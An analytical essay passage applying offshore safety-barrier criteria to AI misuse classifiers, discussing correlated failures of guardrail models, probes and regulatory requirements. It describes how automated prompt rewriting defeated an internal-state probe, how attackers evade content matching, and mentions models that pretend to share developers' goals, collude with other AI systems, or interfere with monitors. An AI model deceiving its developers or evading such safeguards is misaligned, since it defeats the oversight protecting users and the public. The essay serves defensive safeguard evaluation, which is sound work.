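There is a good argument for leaving survivability out of a classifier's standard. The criterion exists because accidents destroy equipment, and harmful content does not destroy a model. Facebook's detection software was intact after the Christchurch broadcast. Even if a data centre fire destroyed the servers, the operator could load an identical copy of the model elsewhere, which is impossible with a burnt valve. The other problems seem to be covered elsewhere. The ability to handle a surge is capacity, which is part of functionality. A shortage of reviewers is a failed dependency, and interference is a matter for computer security. NOPSEMA allows operators to leave out criteria that are not relevant to a procedure, so a classifier's standard could presumably mark survivability "not applicable".

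This is true of the model, but the barrier also includes the action that follows the score, and often the people who decide on that action. PSA puts "survive" in quotation marks when it defines robustness, perhaps because people and procedures can fail in an accident without being destroyed. On Piper Alpha, equipment that had lost its power supply was useless even if it had not burned.

The better reason to keep the criterion is that a system can have high average availability and still fail when it is needed most. Suppose a platform's matching software is available 99.9% of the time, which means it is down for 8.76 hours a year. If those hours are scattered at random, few of them will fall on the day after an attack. But if the surge in uploads overloads the software, they may all fall on that day. In that case, at Christchurch's average of 62,500 uploads an hour, nearly 550,000 copies would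 go unchecked, and the platform would still meet a 99.9% availability standard that had failed to control the risk.

Survivability concerns cases where the event that creates the need for a barrier also makes the barrier less likely to work. A surge is one such case, since the attack produces both the copies and the edits that defeat matching. Interference is another, because the misbehaving agent is itself the hazard. The loss of reviewers only sometimes qualifies. If a broken cable cuts reviewers off on an ordinary day, that is an outage like Cloudflare's and belongs under availability. The pandemic, though, took reviewers away from YouTube and at the same time brought a wave of medical misinformation that needed review.

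Operators can test for all of these conditions using the same three elements as a valve's fire rating: a load, a duration and a permitted loss. For a surge, the load could be 17 uploads a second in 800 altered versions, as at Christchurch. The four GIFCT responses in 2026 lasted between 23 and 46 hours, so a duration of two days would be reasonable. The permitted loss would be a maximum share of copies that get through and a maximum time to add a new version's hash. A team that has not seen the matching software's settings should make the altered copies, because otherwise the test will contain mostly edits the developers already thought of.

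To test the loss of reviewers, an operator could have the software and the reviewers decide separately on the same sample of flagged items, and apply neither decision until the two are compared. The disagreements would help the operator estimate, before an emergency, how many extra false blocks would result from relying on the software alone. To find harmful items that the software never flagged, the operator would also need a sample of unflagged items. To test for interference, testers could run an agent with its normal permissions in an isolated copy of the system, and check whether the monitor's coverage is still complete at the end of a long task.

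These tests are weaker evidence than a fire test. Flames at a given temperature affect valves of the same design in much the same way, but the people who re-edited the Christchurch video learned what worked by uploading versions until one got through. Passing a test with last year's edits shows only that a platform can survive last year's surge. The platform would have to repeat the test with new edits, probably more often than an offshore operator has to replace a fire-rated valve.

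## Independence: programs and models that fail on the same inputs

If one classifier misses too much, an operator can put a second one behind it. This helps only to the extent that the second catches what the first missed. Offshore engineers look for shared physical causes of failure, such as the identical transmitters on NOPSEMA's storage tank or a technician who calibrates every detector wrongly. In software, a hard input is a less visible shared cause. It can make two programs fail even if they have different authors, run on different machines and share no code.

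### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

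Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

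Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, since the specification was clear. They concluded that the benefit of extra versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless. They also cautioned that they had tested only one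 application.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this can happen. Write *θ*(*x*) for the chance that a randomly chosen program, written to the specification, fails on input *x*. On any one input, two separately written programs do fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². But *θ* is higher for some inputs than for others. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the average over all inputs as

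P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the pair does worse on average than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose that 90% of harmful messages are plain and a typical classifier misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are obscure and it misses 55% of those. The overall miss rate is 10%. If two separately trained classifiers have these miss rates and their errors are independent within each group, 0.25% of the plain messages and about 30% of the obscure ones would get past both. That is 3.25% of all harmful messages, over three times the 1% expected if errors were independent across all messages.

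Popov and Littlewood also describe a later model in which the teams must use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the model replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If it is, the pair would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

They warn that some kinds of testing reduce diversity. An operator might run two classifiers on the same messages and correct whichever one is wrong when they disagree. If each misses 10% and both miss the same 3%, correcting every disagreement would lower each miss rate to 3%. But both classifiers would then miss the same messages, so the pair would still miss 3%.

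Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs in which both programs had failures and came from different coding systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

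### When two models are both wrong

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The first contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The second contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The third contains the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

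The multiple-choice analysis compared every pair of models on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models of similar size or with the same base architecture. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong. According to the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. An operator who moves two classifiers to newer and better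 base models may therefore reduce each one's misses while making the remaining misses more alike.

These percentages do not carry over directly to classifier barriers. Two classifiers that both miss a harmful item always agree, because "harmless" is the only wrong answer they can give. The important figure for a barrier is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure includes only cases where both are wrong, so it does not show how frequent those cases are.

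### Two barriers that each miss 10%

Suppose that each of two barriers misses a share *p* of harmful items, and that an item gets through only if both miss it. The correlation *φ* between their misses is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that gets through is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that both barriers miss an item if they fail independently. Dependence can add at most *p*(1 − *p*), which would bring the total to *p*, the same as with one barrier. *φ* is the fraction of that maximum that occurs. With *p* = 10% and *φ* = 0.5, both barriers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of items, so the second barrier misses 55% of the items that the first one missed.

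Reliability engineers more often use the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. It is still the default model for common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Each barrier's miss rate then has two parts, *βp* from the common cause and (1 − *β*)*p* of its own. Both barriers miss an item if the common cause is present or if their own failures happen to coincide, so the share that gets through is approximately

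*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *β* = 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.8%.

The invented service from earlier receives 100,000 harmful requests a day. The table shows how many would get through.

| Second barrier | Joint miss rate | Harmful requests let through per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 10,000 |
| Independent of the first | 1% | 1,000 |
| Common-cause share of 10% | 1.8% | 1,810 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 5,500 |
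| Misses exactly the same items | 10% | 10,000 |

The beta factor suits calculations of joint downtime because it describes events that disable both barriers, such as a power cut or a bad configuration file. For misses, which come from the inputs and usually involve no such event, the correlation is easier to measure and interpret.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical beta factors of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values if components share their environment, design or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate the factor by scoring a system on several such features. In the method that *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses for nuclear plants, a system with the worst score on every feature has a beta factor of 30%.

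The correlation can mislead when the barriers have different miss rates. Suppose one barrier misses 10% of harmful items, and a second misses those same items and others, 40% in all. The second barrier adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.41, the highest value these two miss rates allow. The joint miss rate is a clearer measure here because it is 10%, the same as the first barrier's miss rate alone.

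### Guardrails tested on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses for barriers that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. The test set included 560 actions that a barrier should block. One barrier was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges, both Anthropic models, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened for 5.2% of the actions, or 29, a correlation of about 0.43. The equivalent beta factor is about 46%, well above the value for the worst equipment in the nuclear method. An operator who used a typical equipment value of 10% would therefore badly underestimate the joint misses.

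Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the same judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is plausible, since matching patterns is very different from reading an action for its meaning. A judge from another company added much less diversity. When Yang added one from DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the same-company judges' misses overlapped with each other.

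Yang does not claim to have shown that the rules are independent of the judges. The 1.3% comes from seven actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang fixed the limits for a test of independence in advance, and every pairing of the rules with a judge failed it, mostly because there was too little data. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the barriers, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

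An independent barrier can still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in the part of the test set covering cloud systems and other areas they were not designed for. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule set's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. These figures count an action sent to a human reviewer as a miss. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so measuring the rules alone would have shown a one-fifth improvement when the whole system had not improved.

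### What two classifiers can have in common

Two classifiers can share many things besides a blind spot for hard inputs.

| Shared component | How it can make both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| Base model | Both inherit the same weakness, for example in Welsh |
| Training data | Neither has seen examples of a new kind of harm |
| Labelling policy | Both let through a category that the policy leaves out |
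| Vendor | One faulty update reaches both |
| Hosting | One outage stops both |
| Threshold owner | One person misreads a setting and weakens both |
| Human reviewers | A staff shortage leaves both without a decision |

Classifiers with different names may share a base model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four public guardrail models. Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Aegis both derive from Meta's Llama models, while MD-Judge derives from Mistral's and ShieldGemma from Google's Gemma. Judging by the pattern in Kim and colleagues' data, an operator choosing two of these would do better not to pair Llama Guard 3 with Aegis, although only testing the models together could confirm this.

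A gap in a shared labelling policy is harder to detect by testing. Anthropic's input and output classifiers learn from the same constitution, so if it omits a dangerous category, both will probably let that content through. Testers who label their examples with the same constitution would mark those items harmless, so the results would not count them as misses. Finding the gap takes someone who works from a different definition of harm or from incidents.

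The threshold owner plays the same role as NOPSEMA's technician. An administrator who mistakes Microsoft's "High" setting for the strictest could repeat the error on every filter in one afternoon, even if the filters came from different companies.

A barrier may pass difficult cases to human reviewers instead of deciding, so its miss rate depends partly on them. One of Yang's judges, which the records list as GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 actions to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all of those and 9.8% if nobody looks at them. If two classifiers rely on the same review team, both could have very low miss rates when the team handles every case, but both rates could rise together when it doesn't.

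Designers of robots face a similar problem when one AI model checks another's plans. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) want a guardrail to share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it checks, and to share as little training data as possible. They concede that this may be hard to ensure, because models from different companies can still have data, design choices and evaluation methods in common. They therefore call for measures of statistical dependence that would show when such a guardrail is useful as an independent check. A list of shared components helps an operator decide where to look, but it can't measure how dependent the models are. A list alone would not have predicted Yang's finding that changing the method helped when changing the vendor hardly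 did.

### Reading the guarded model's own state

Some classifiers are designed to share a component with the model they guard. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise harmful requests from these numbers. The first stage in the final version of Anthropic's classifiers is such a probe, and it uses little compute.

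A probe can also detect harm that the guarded model fails to act on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports this for a Qwen model given harmful prompts in Amharic. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the prompts, but the model did not refuse 52.1% of the full set, even after the researchers had intervened. At least 35.7% were therefore both flagged and not refused. A barrier that blocked on the classifier's score would have stopped those, so a classifier that shares an internal state with the model does not always fail when the model does.

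The dependence may show up only under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around the same language model, including a probe on one of its middle layers and a separate guardrail model. On ordinary prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). It blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts. But after an automated search rewrote the prompts to succeed, the probe blocked none of the 100, because the rewriting moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. The separate guardrail model blocked 96% of the rewritten prompts.

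On a second language model, a probe at the same depth blocked 49% of the rewritten prompts. The three safeguards that used only the text performed the same with both models. An operator who updates the guarded model therefore has to retest its probes, even if they haven't changed.

These results come from two older, fairly small open models and simple linear probes. They suggest treating a probe and the guarded model's own refusals as dependent until a test shows otherwise. They don't show that Anthropic's probe has the same weakness, and its red-teaming found only one high-risk vulnerability.

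In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage misses. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful exchanges, the pair would miss 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is worse than either alone. An operator who counted the stages as redundant barriers would wrongly calculate 0.1², or 1%. The second stage is there to remove false blocks. To keep misses low, the first stage has to pass on far more exchanges than are actually harmful, which is consistent with the 5.5% it sent on in the live trial.

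### Shared weaknesses in the model's training

The guarded model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is itself a layer of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine to what extent different ways of training a model to behave safely would fail under the same conditions.

They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training on human ratings of a model's answers (RLHF), training on an AI's ratings (RLAIF), and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

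- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

The last two of the three techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, which doesn't arise when people give the ratings. Using all three would therefore add less protection than using three independent techniques.

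Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think would expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty, and they judge it resistant to most of the conditions that defeat debate. According to their table, dangerous generalisation could defeat both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

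Dung and Mai's analysis is a set of judgements, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques that share a vulnerability won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so the table can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, but suggest it is a promising addition to the techniques they compare because it works so differently. Classifiers fit that description, except perhaps probes, which depend on the representations that training shapes.

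### Counting joint misses

A partly dependent barrier is still useful because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard lowers the miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. With a correlation of 0.5, it cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%, and Yang's two Anthropic judges together missed half as many actions as either did alone. In the experiment with AI-written programs, majority votes among three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, which the other two could outvote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a broader study by Nogueira and colleagues in which votes among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have given.

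That is a good argument for adding barriers, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. An operator who did so in the example would expect 1,000 harmful requests a day to get through, when the actual number would be 5,500. A second barrier can also block more harmless items, since each item has two chances of being blocked by mistake. If each barrier stops 1% of harmless items, the pair stops between 1% and 2%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although measurements of the separate safeguards had suggested 60%.

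To measure dependence, a tester gives both barriers the same harmful items and counts the ones that both miss. For two barriers that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5, a test on 1,000 items would look like this:

| | Second barrier catches | Second barrier misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| First barrier catches | 855 | 45 |
| First barrier misses | 45 | 55 |

If the misses were independent, the bottom right-hand cell would contain about 10 items instead of 55. The operator can't detect this dependence from two miss rates measured on separate test sets, or from ordinary operating logs if the second barrier scores only what the first lets through. The operator would have to run both barriers on a sample of all traffic, including items the first has blocked.

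A large dependence is easy to find, but a small one takes much more data. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 1.8% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 harmful items. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, but classifiers miss far more often than that.

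Counting joint misses on a fixed set of items doesn't cover an attacker who works on both barriers at once, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled safeguards. Wherever there were enough successes to compare, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had implied. The strength of a safeguard also depended on the attack. The guardrail model let 3% of attacks succeed under one method of rewriting prompts, but 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort. To count two classifiers as two barriers, an operator would need to measure joint misses in both kinds of test and repeat the tests whenever either classifier or the guarded model changes.

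## Requirements already written for barriers that face an attacker

Offshore installations can face sabotage and attempts to break into their control systems as well as accidents, and the Norwegian petroleum industry has begun to write performance requirements for barriers against such attacks. British and European authorities have separately set out what AI developers should show about their safeguards. The AI documents cover attackers in more detail than the offshore ones, which are better guides to expressing a property as a number.

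### Cameras, guards and saboteurs

PSA covers security in an appendix to its 2017 memorandum. It argues that barrier management applies to security because an attack, like a gas leak, is outside normal operation, and that its principles make work on security more systematic. The appendix's example first describes the attackers, three people with limited knowledge but strong motivation who try to break into a base and put explosives in a basket that is about to go offshore.

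The barrier consists of equipment, guards and what the guards do. Cameras must pick out a person who walks, creeps or jumps, at any hour and in any weather. Guards must verify an alarm and notify the police within two minutes, and they train every week in handling aggressors. The camera requirement is quite close to one for a classifier, except that it lists ways of moving rather than ways of wording a request. PSA gives a figure of 10% but does not explain whether this is a detection rate or, for example, how much of the picture the person must fill, so it is unclear how often a camera may miss someone.

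PSA also uses the term "balanced security", which has no direct counterpart in the five criteria. Security is balanced when the barriers together delay intruders for longer than the guards take to respond, and when doors, walls and windows are equally hard to break through. If a fence and a door hold intruders up for six minutes and the guards arrive in four, the barriers work, even though the intruders could eventually have got through both. A classifier that rarely misses harmful requests in English but often misses them in Welsh is unbalanced in the second sense. The weakness would barely affect an average over ordinary traffic, but an attacker who knew about it would exploit it by writing in Welsh.

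### Deciding what counts as a cybersecurity barrier

PSA says the same principles apply to cybersecurity, but its worked example covers only physical security. Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) provide a method for the digital case in *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*. They work at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and developed the method with companies in the industry. Two companies had already added cybersecurity to the 20 to 25 performance standards that each uses for safety, but in very different ways. Cybersecurity standards rarely use the word "barrier", and a 2022 literature review found no publication that defined a cybersecurity barrier.

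Øien and colleagues define a barrier against cyberattacks as a measure meant to detect abnormal conditions, stop them from turning into an attack, or limit the damage from one. Safety barriers deal with energy that escapes its normal path, such as burning gas. In barriers against cyberattacks, information takes the place of energy. A classifier that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for a chemical weapon fits this description fairly well.

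The method sorts the requirements of an existing cybersecurity standard into three groups. For malware, checking that a memory stick is clean before plugging it in is part of normal operation. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier. Testing and promptly updating that software is a "performance-influencing factor", which affects how well the barrier works.

Øien and colleagues distinguished barriers from measures that belong to normal operation in IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. They judged that 34 of the 87 requirements in one part concern barriers, and 28 of the 51 in another. The measures that belong to normal operation include screen locks, authentication and background checks.

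A malware scanner is probably the closest equivalent to a classifier barrier in these standards, since both judge items that somebody may have disguised. The same sorting is useful for AI. Training a model to refuse harmful requests shapes its normal behavior, while a classifier handles the cases where that training is not enough. Keeping the classifier's training examples up to date would be a performance-influencing factor.

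Some cases are harder to classify, and Øien and colleagues concede that settling them under their definition requires cybersecurity experts. The classification matters less because they have operators follow up every cybersecurity requirement the operators have adopted, whether or not it concerns a barrier.

### Ten back-ups in two weeks

Cybersecurity standards often require a company to have a security measure without specifying how well it must work. A control system whose back-up function fails every other day could still meet such a requirement. Norwegian barrier regulations require verifiable performance, so the method adds performance requirements that can be checked.

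For barriers that face an attacker, Øien and colleagues keep PSA's three properties (functionality, integrity and robustness) and don't add a fourth, but they change how operators apply them. The same barrier can have different requirements in different zones of a facility, depending on the risk and the security level each zone needs. An operator can also set requirements for the performance-influencing factors, such as the competence of the person who makes the back-ups.

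In the worked example, daily back-ups must be 90% reliable. The operator checks ten back-ups from the last two weeks and rates the barrier green if at most one failed, yellow if two to four failed, and red if five or more failed. Yellow and red both mean that the barrier is impaired.

The rule is easy to use, but ten is a small sample. If failures are independent and the true reliability is exactly 90%, the chance of a green result is

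0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 74%,

so a system that meets its requirement will look impaired about a quarter of the time. A system that is only 80% reliable, with twice the permitted failures, will still be green 38% of the time. Repeating the check helps a good deal, because such a system would be green three times in a row only about 5% of the time. (Øien and colleagues call the example simplified.)

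The example also leaves out the attacker. Ransomware gangs often try to delete or encrypt a victim's back-ups before demanding money, so the attack that creates the need for a back-up can also destroy it. Ten good back-ups in a fortnight without an attack don't show whether back-ups would survive one. The other requirements Øien and colleagues suggest cover how often back-ups happen, whether they are correct and how competent the staff are. None of these requirements measures robustness, and none sets a detection rate for malware scanners, which would have been the most useful example for classifiers. There is no worked requirement for independence either, although the Norwegian rule on "sufficient independence" also covers cybersecurity barriers.

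Completeness was another difficulty, because a company that starts from a standard has to assume that the standard has no gaps, and one that starts from attack scenarios has to assume that none is missing. Confidentiality can also limit what is possible for a particular project or facility. The companies' attempts were "long journeys", and Øien and colleagues expect their own method to take significant effort too.

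### What the AI Security Institute asks developers to show

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* recommends how developers should assess the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the advice in five steps:

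1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the threat actors and the assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors off it altogether, and some maintain the others over time.
3. Document evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
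4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

AISI also sees value in inviting outsiders to criticise this justification. This resembles the British offshore arrangement, in which the operator writes the standard and then has to defend it, except that AISI's steps are voluntary.

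The first step is the weak point. AISI's example turns a usage policy into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" people from using the model for malicious cyberattacks. No classifier could meet that requirement if it were taken literally. Developers will have to read it as "prevent often enough", but they could follow all five steps without stating how often is enough.

The AI Security Institute's later paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* comes closer to a numerical requirement. It proposes thresholds for how effective safeguards must be, measured by the effort it takes to evade them. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes a hypothetical developer whose red-teamers estimate this effort. The developer then enters the estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI assistant would help people who want to misuse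 it. The purpose is to use the test results in a complete argument that the safeguards keep the risk low.

For a barrier that faces an attacker, the effort needed to defeat it is a better measure than a miss rate because it accounts for what the attacker learns from each refusal. It is much like the delay a fence causes. But the effort depends on who is attacking, and it can fall sharply once somebody shares a method. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final classifier system took 30 hours to find, but someone given the finished prompt might have needed only minutes to exploit it.

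### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more detailed. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. The code's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), still offers the July 2025 text and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

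The code requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The safeguards it lists include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, as well as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users.

A company first has to define measurable risk tiers, such as levels of ability to help with a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the safeguards are less effective than expected, for example because someone gets round them or turns them off.

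Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this decision. The report must describe every safeguard, its limitations and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

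The more a decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The tests must cover whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. After release, the company gives outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. Evaluators could compare the two versions to separate a classifier's effect from the model's own refusals.

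The code contains many precise numbers, but they concern procedures and the protection of the model's weights. Companies generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months. If a model's involvement leads to a death, they must report it within 10 days of learning of that involvement, and their later reports must analyse any safeguards that failed. The code calls for encryption of at least 256-bit strength for unreleased weights.

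The code requires companies to plan for outside attackers when they protect the model's weights, and it describes those attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no such description of people who try to jailbreak the model. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, but the company decides who those people are.

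### Two lists with the same gaps

The table compares these documents against the five criteria. The Norwegian column combines PSA's security appendix, the barrier regulation, and the method of Øien and colleagues. The AISI column covers only the five steps.

| Criterion | Norwegian security barriers | AISI's five steps | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | With a measure: guards notify the police within two minutes | Without a measure: safeguards must prevent a named misuse | Without a measure: safeguards must be appropriate to the risk |
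| Availability | With a measure: cameras work 24 hours a day | Absent | Absent |
| Reliability | With a measure: 90% of back-ups succeed (illustrative) | Without a measure: evidence of effectiveness | Without a measure: "sufficiently robust" |
| Survivability | Without a measure: robustness | Absent | Without a measure: tests consider deactivation and subversion |
| Independence | Without a measure: "sufficient independence" | Absent | Absent |

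Neither AI document sets a measure for any of the five criteria. A company would not have to report how much traffic its classifier had failed to check, or whether the classifier fails open, even if the EU phrase "work as planned" is read generously to cover downtime.

The EU code uses the word "independent" throughout to describe evaluators and experts, not safeguards. A company could present two classifiers as two layers of protection even if both were built on the same base model, and nothing in the code would specifically require it to count the attacks that both miss. AISI suggests red-teaming the safeguards separately or all together. Doing both would reveal some of the dependence between safeguards if the testers used the same attacks.

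False blocks also get little attention. A recital in the EU code mentions reducing biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in biomedicine, but no limit on false blocks follows from it.

These gaps are reasonable to the extent that the code has to cover many models and several very different risks, so a single miss rate for all of them would make no sense. HSE does not set a figure for offshore operators either, but it names the properties that a standard should cover where appropriate, and asks for measurable standards. An AI regulator could likewise ask for figures for availability and joint misses, and leave the company to propose and defend them. In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force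 sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

The AI documents include more requirements for upkeep than the five offshore criteria do. AISI puts maintenance safeguards in a separate category, and the EU code requires companies to specify in advance what would invalidate their case. This gap matters little for a valve, because maintenance schedules cover its upkeep, but a classifier that nobody updates can become useless without any fault in its software.

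### Advice from safety engineers

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper from the Norwegian oil company Equinor, distinguishes three roles that AI can have in offshore barriers. It can be a barrier element itself, for instance if it shuts down equipment. It can monitor the condition of other barriers, or it can support operators in a safety-critical task, such as interpreting many alarms at once. A classifier that blocks a message has the first role, and one that flags a message for a reviewer has the third.

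The distinction matters because support can fail even when the software is right, since operators may rely on it too much or distrust it and ignore good advice. Ringstad and colleagues criticise existing approaches to AI risk for treating human oversight as the ultimate barrier and assuming it will be feasible. They also object to judging a model only by laboratory tests, without considering the routines and people around it. The technical problems they list include drift, where inputs move away from the training data, and a shortage of incident data, because a well-run plant produces mostly examples of normal operation. Facebook had a similar shortage of videos of mass shootings.

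Ringstad and colleagues recommend assessing AI for each installation separately, within the company's existing barrier management, and introducing it in a controlled way. Technical barriers should be as independent of each other as practicable. Because some AI systems change as they learn, qualification should continue after approval, for the whole life of the system. They have not yet turned these recommendations into practical tools, and they don't discuss attackers who study a barrier. But their advice to qualify a system repeatedly suits classifiers well, because the inputs change even if the model does not.

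The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether the popular idea of a guardrail is too simple. It draws on safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control the risks of AI, particularly general-purpose AI. It uses two established safety engineering ideas, the hierarchy of controls and layers of protection, to show what this approach could add.

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures by how little they depend on something working at the right moment. Removing a hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineered protections, rules and training, and personal protective equipment. For a chatbot, removing dangerous chemistry from the training data would rank above a classifier, because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. However, legitimate chemists would also lose access to that knowledge, and a capable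 model might still infer some of it. PSA similarly treats barriers as a supplement to safe and robust solutions.

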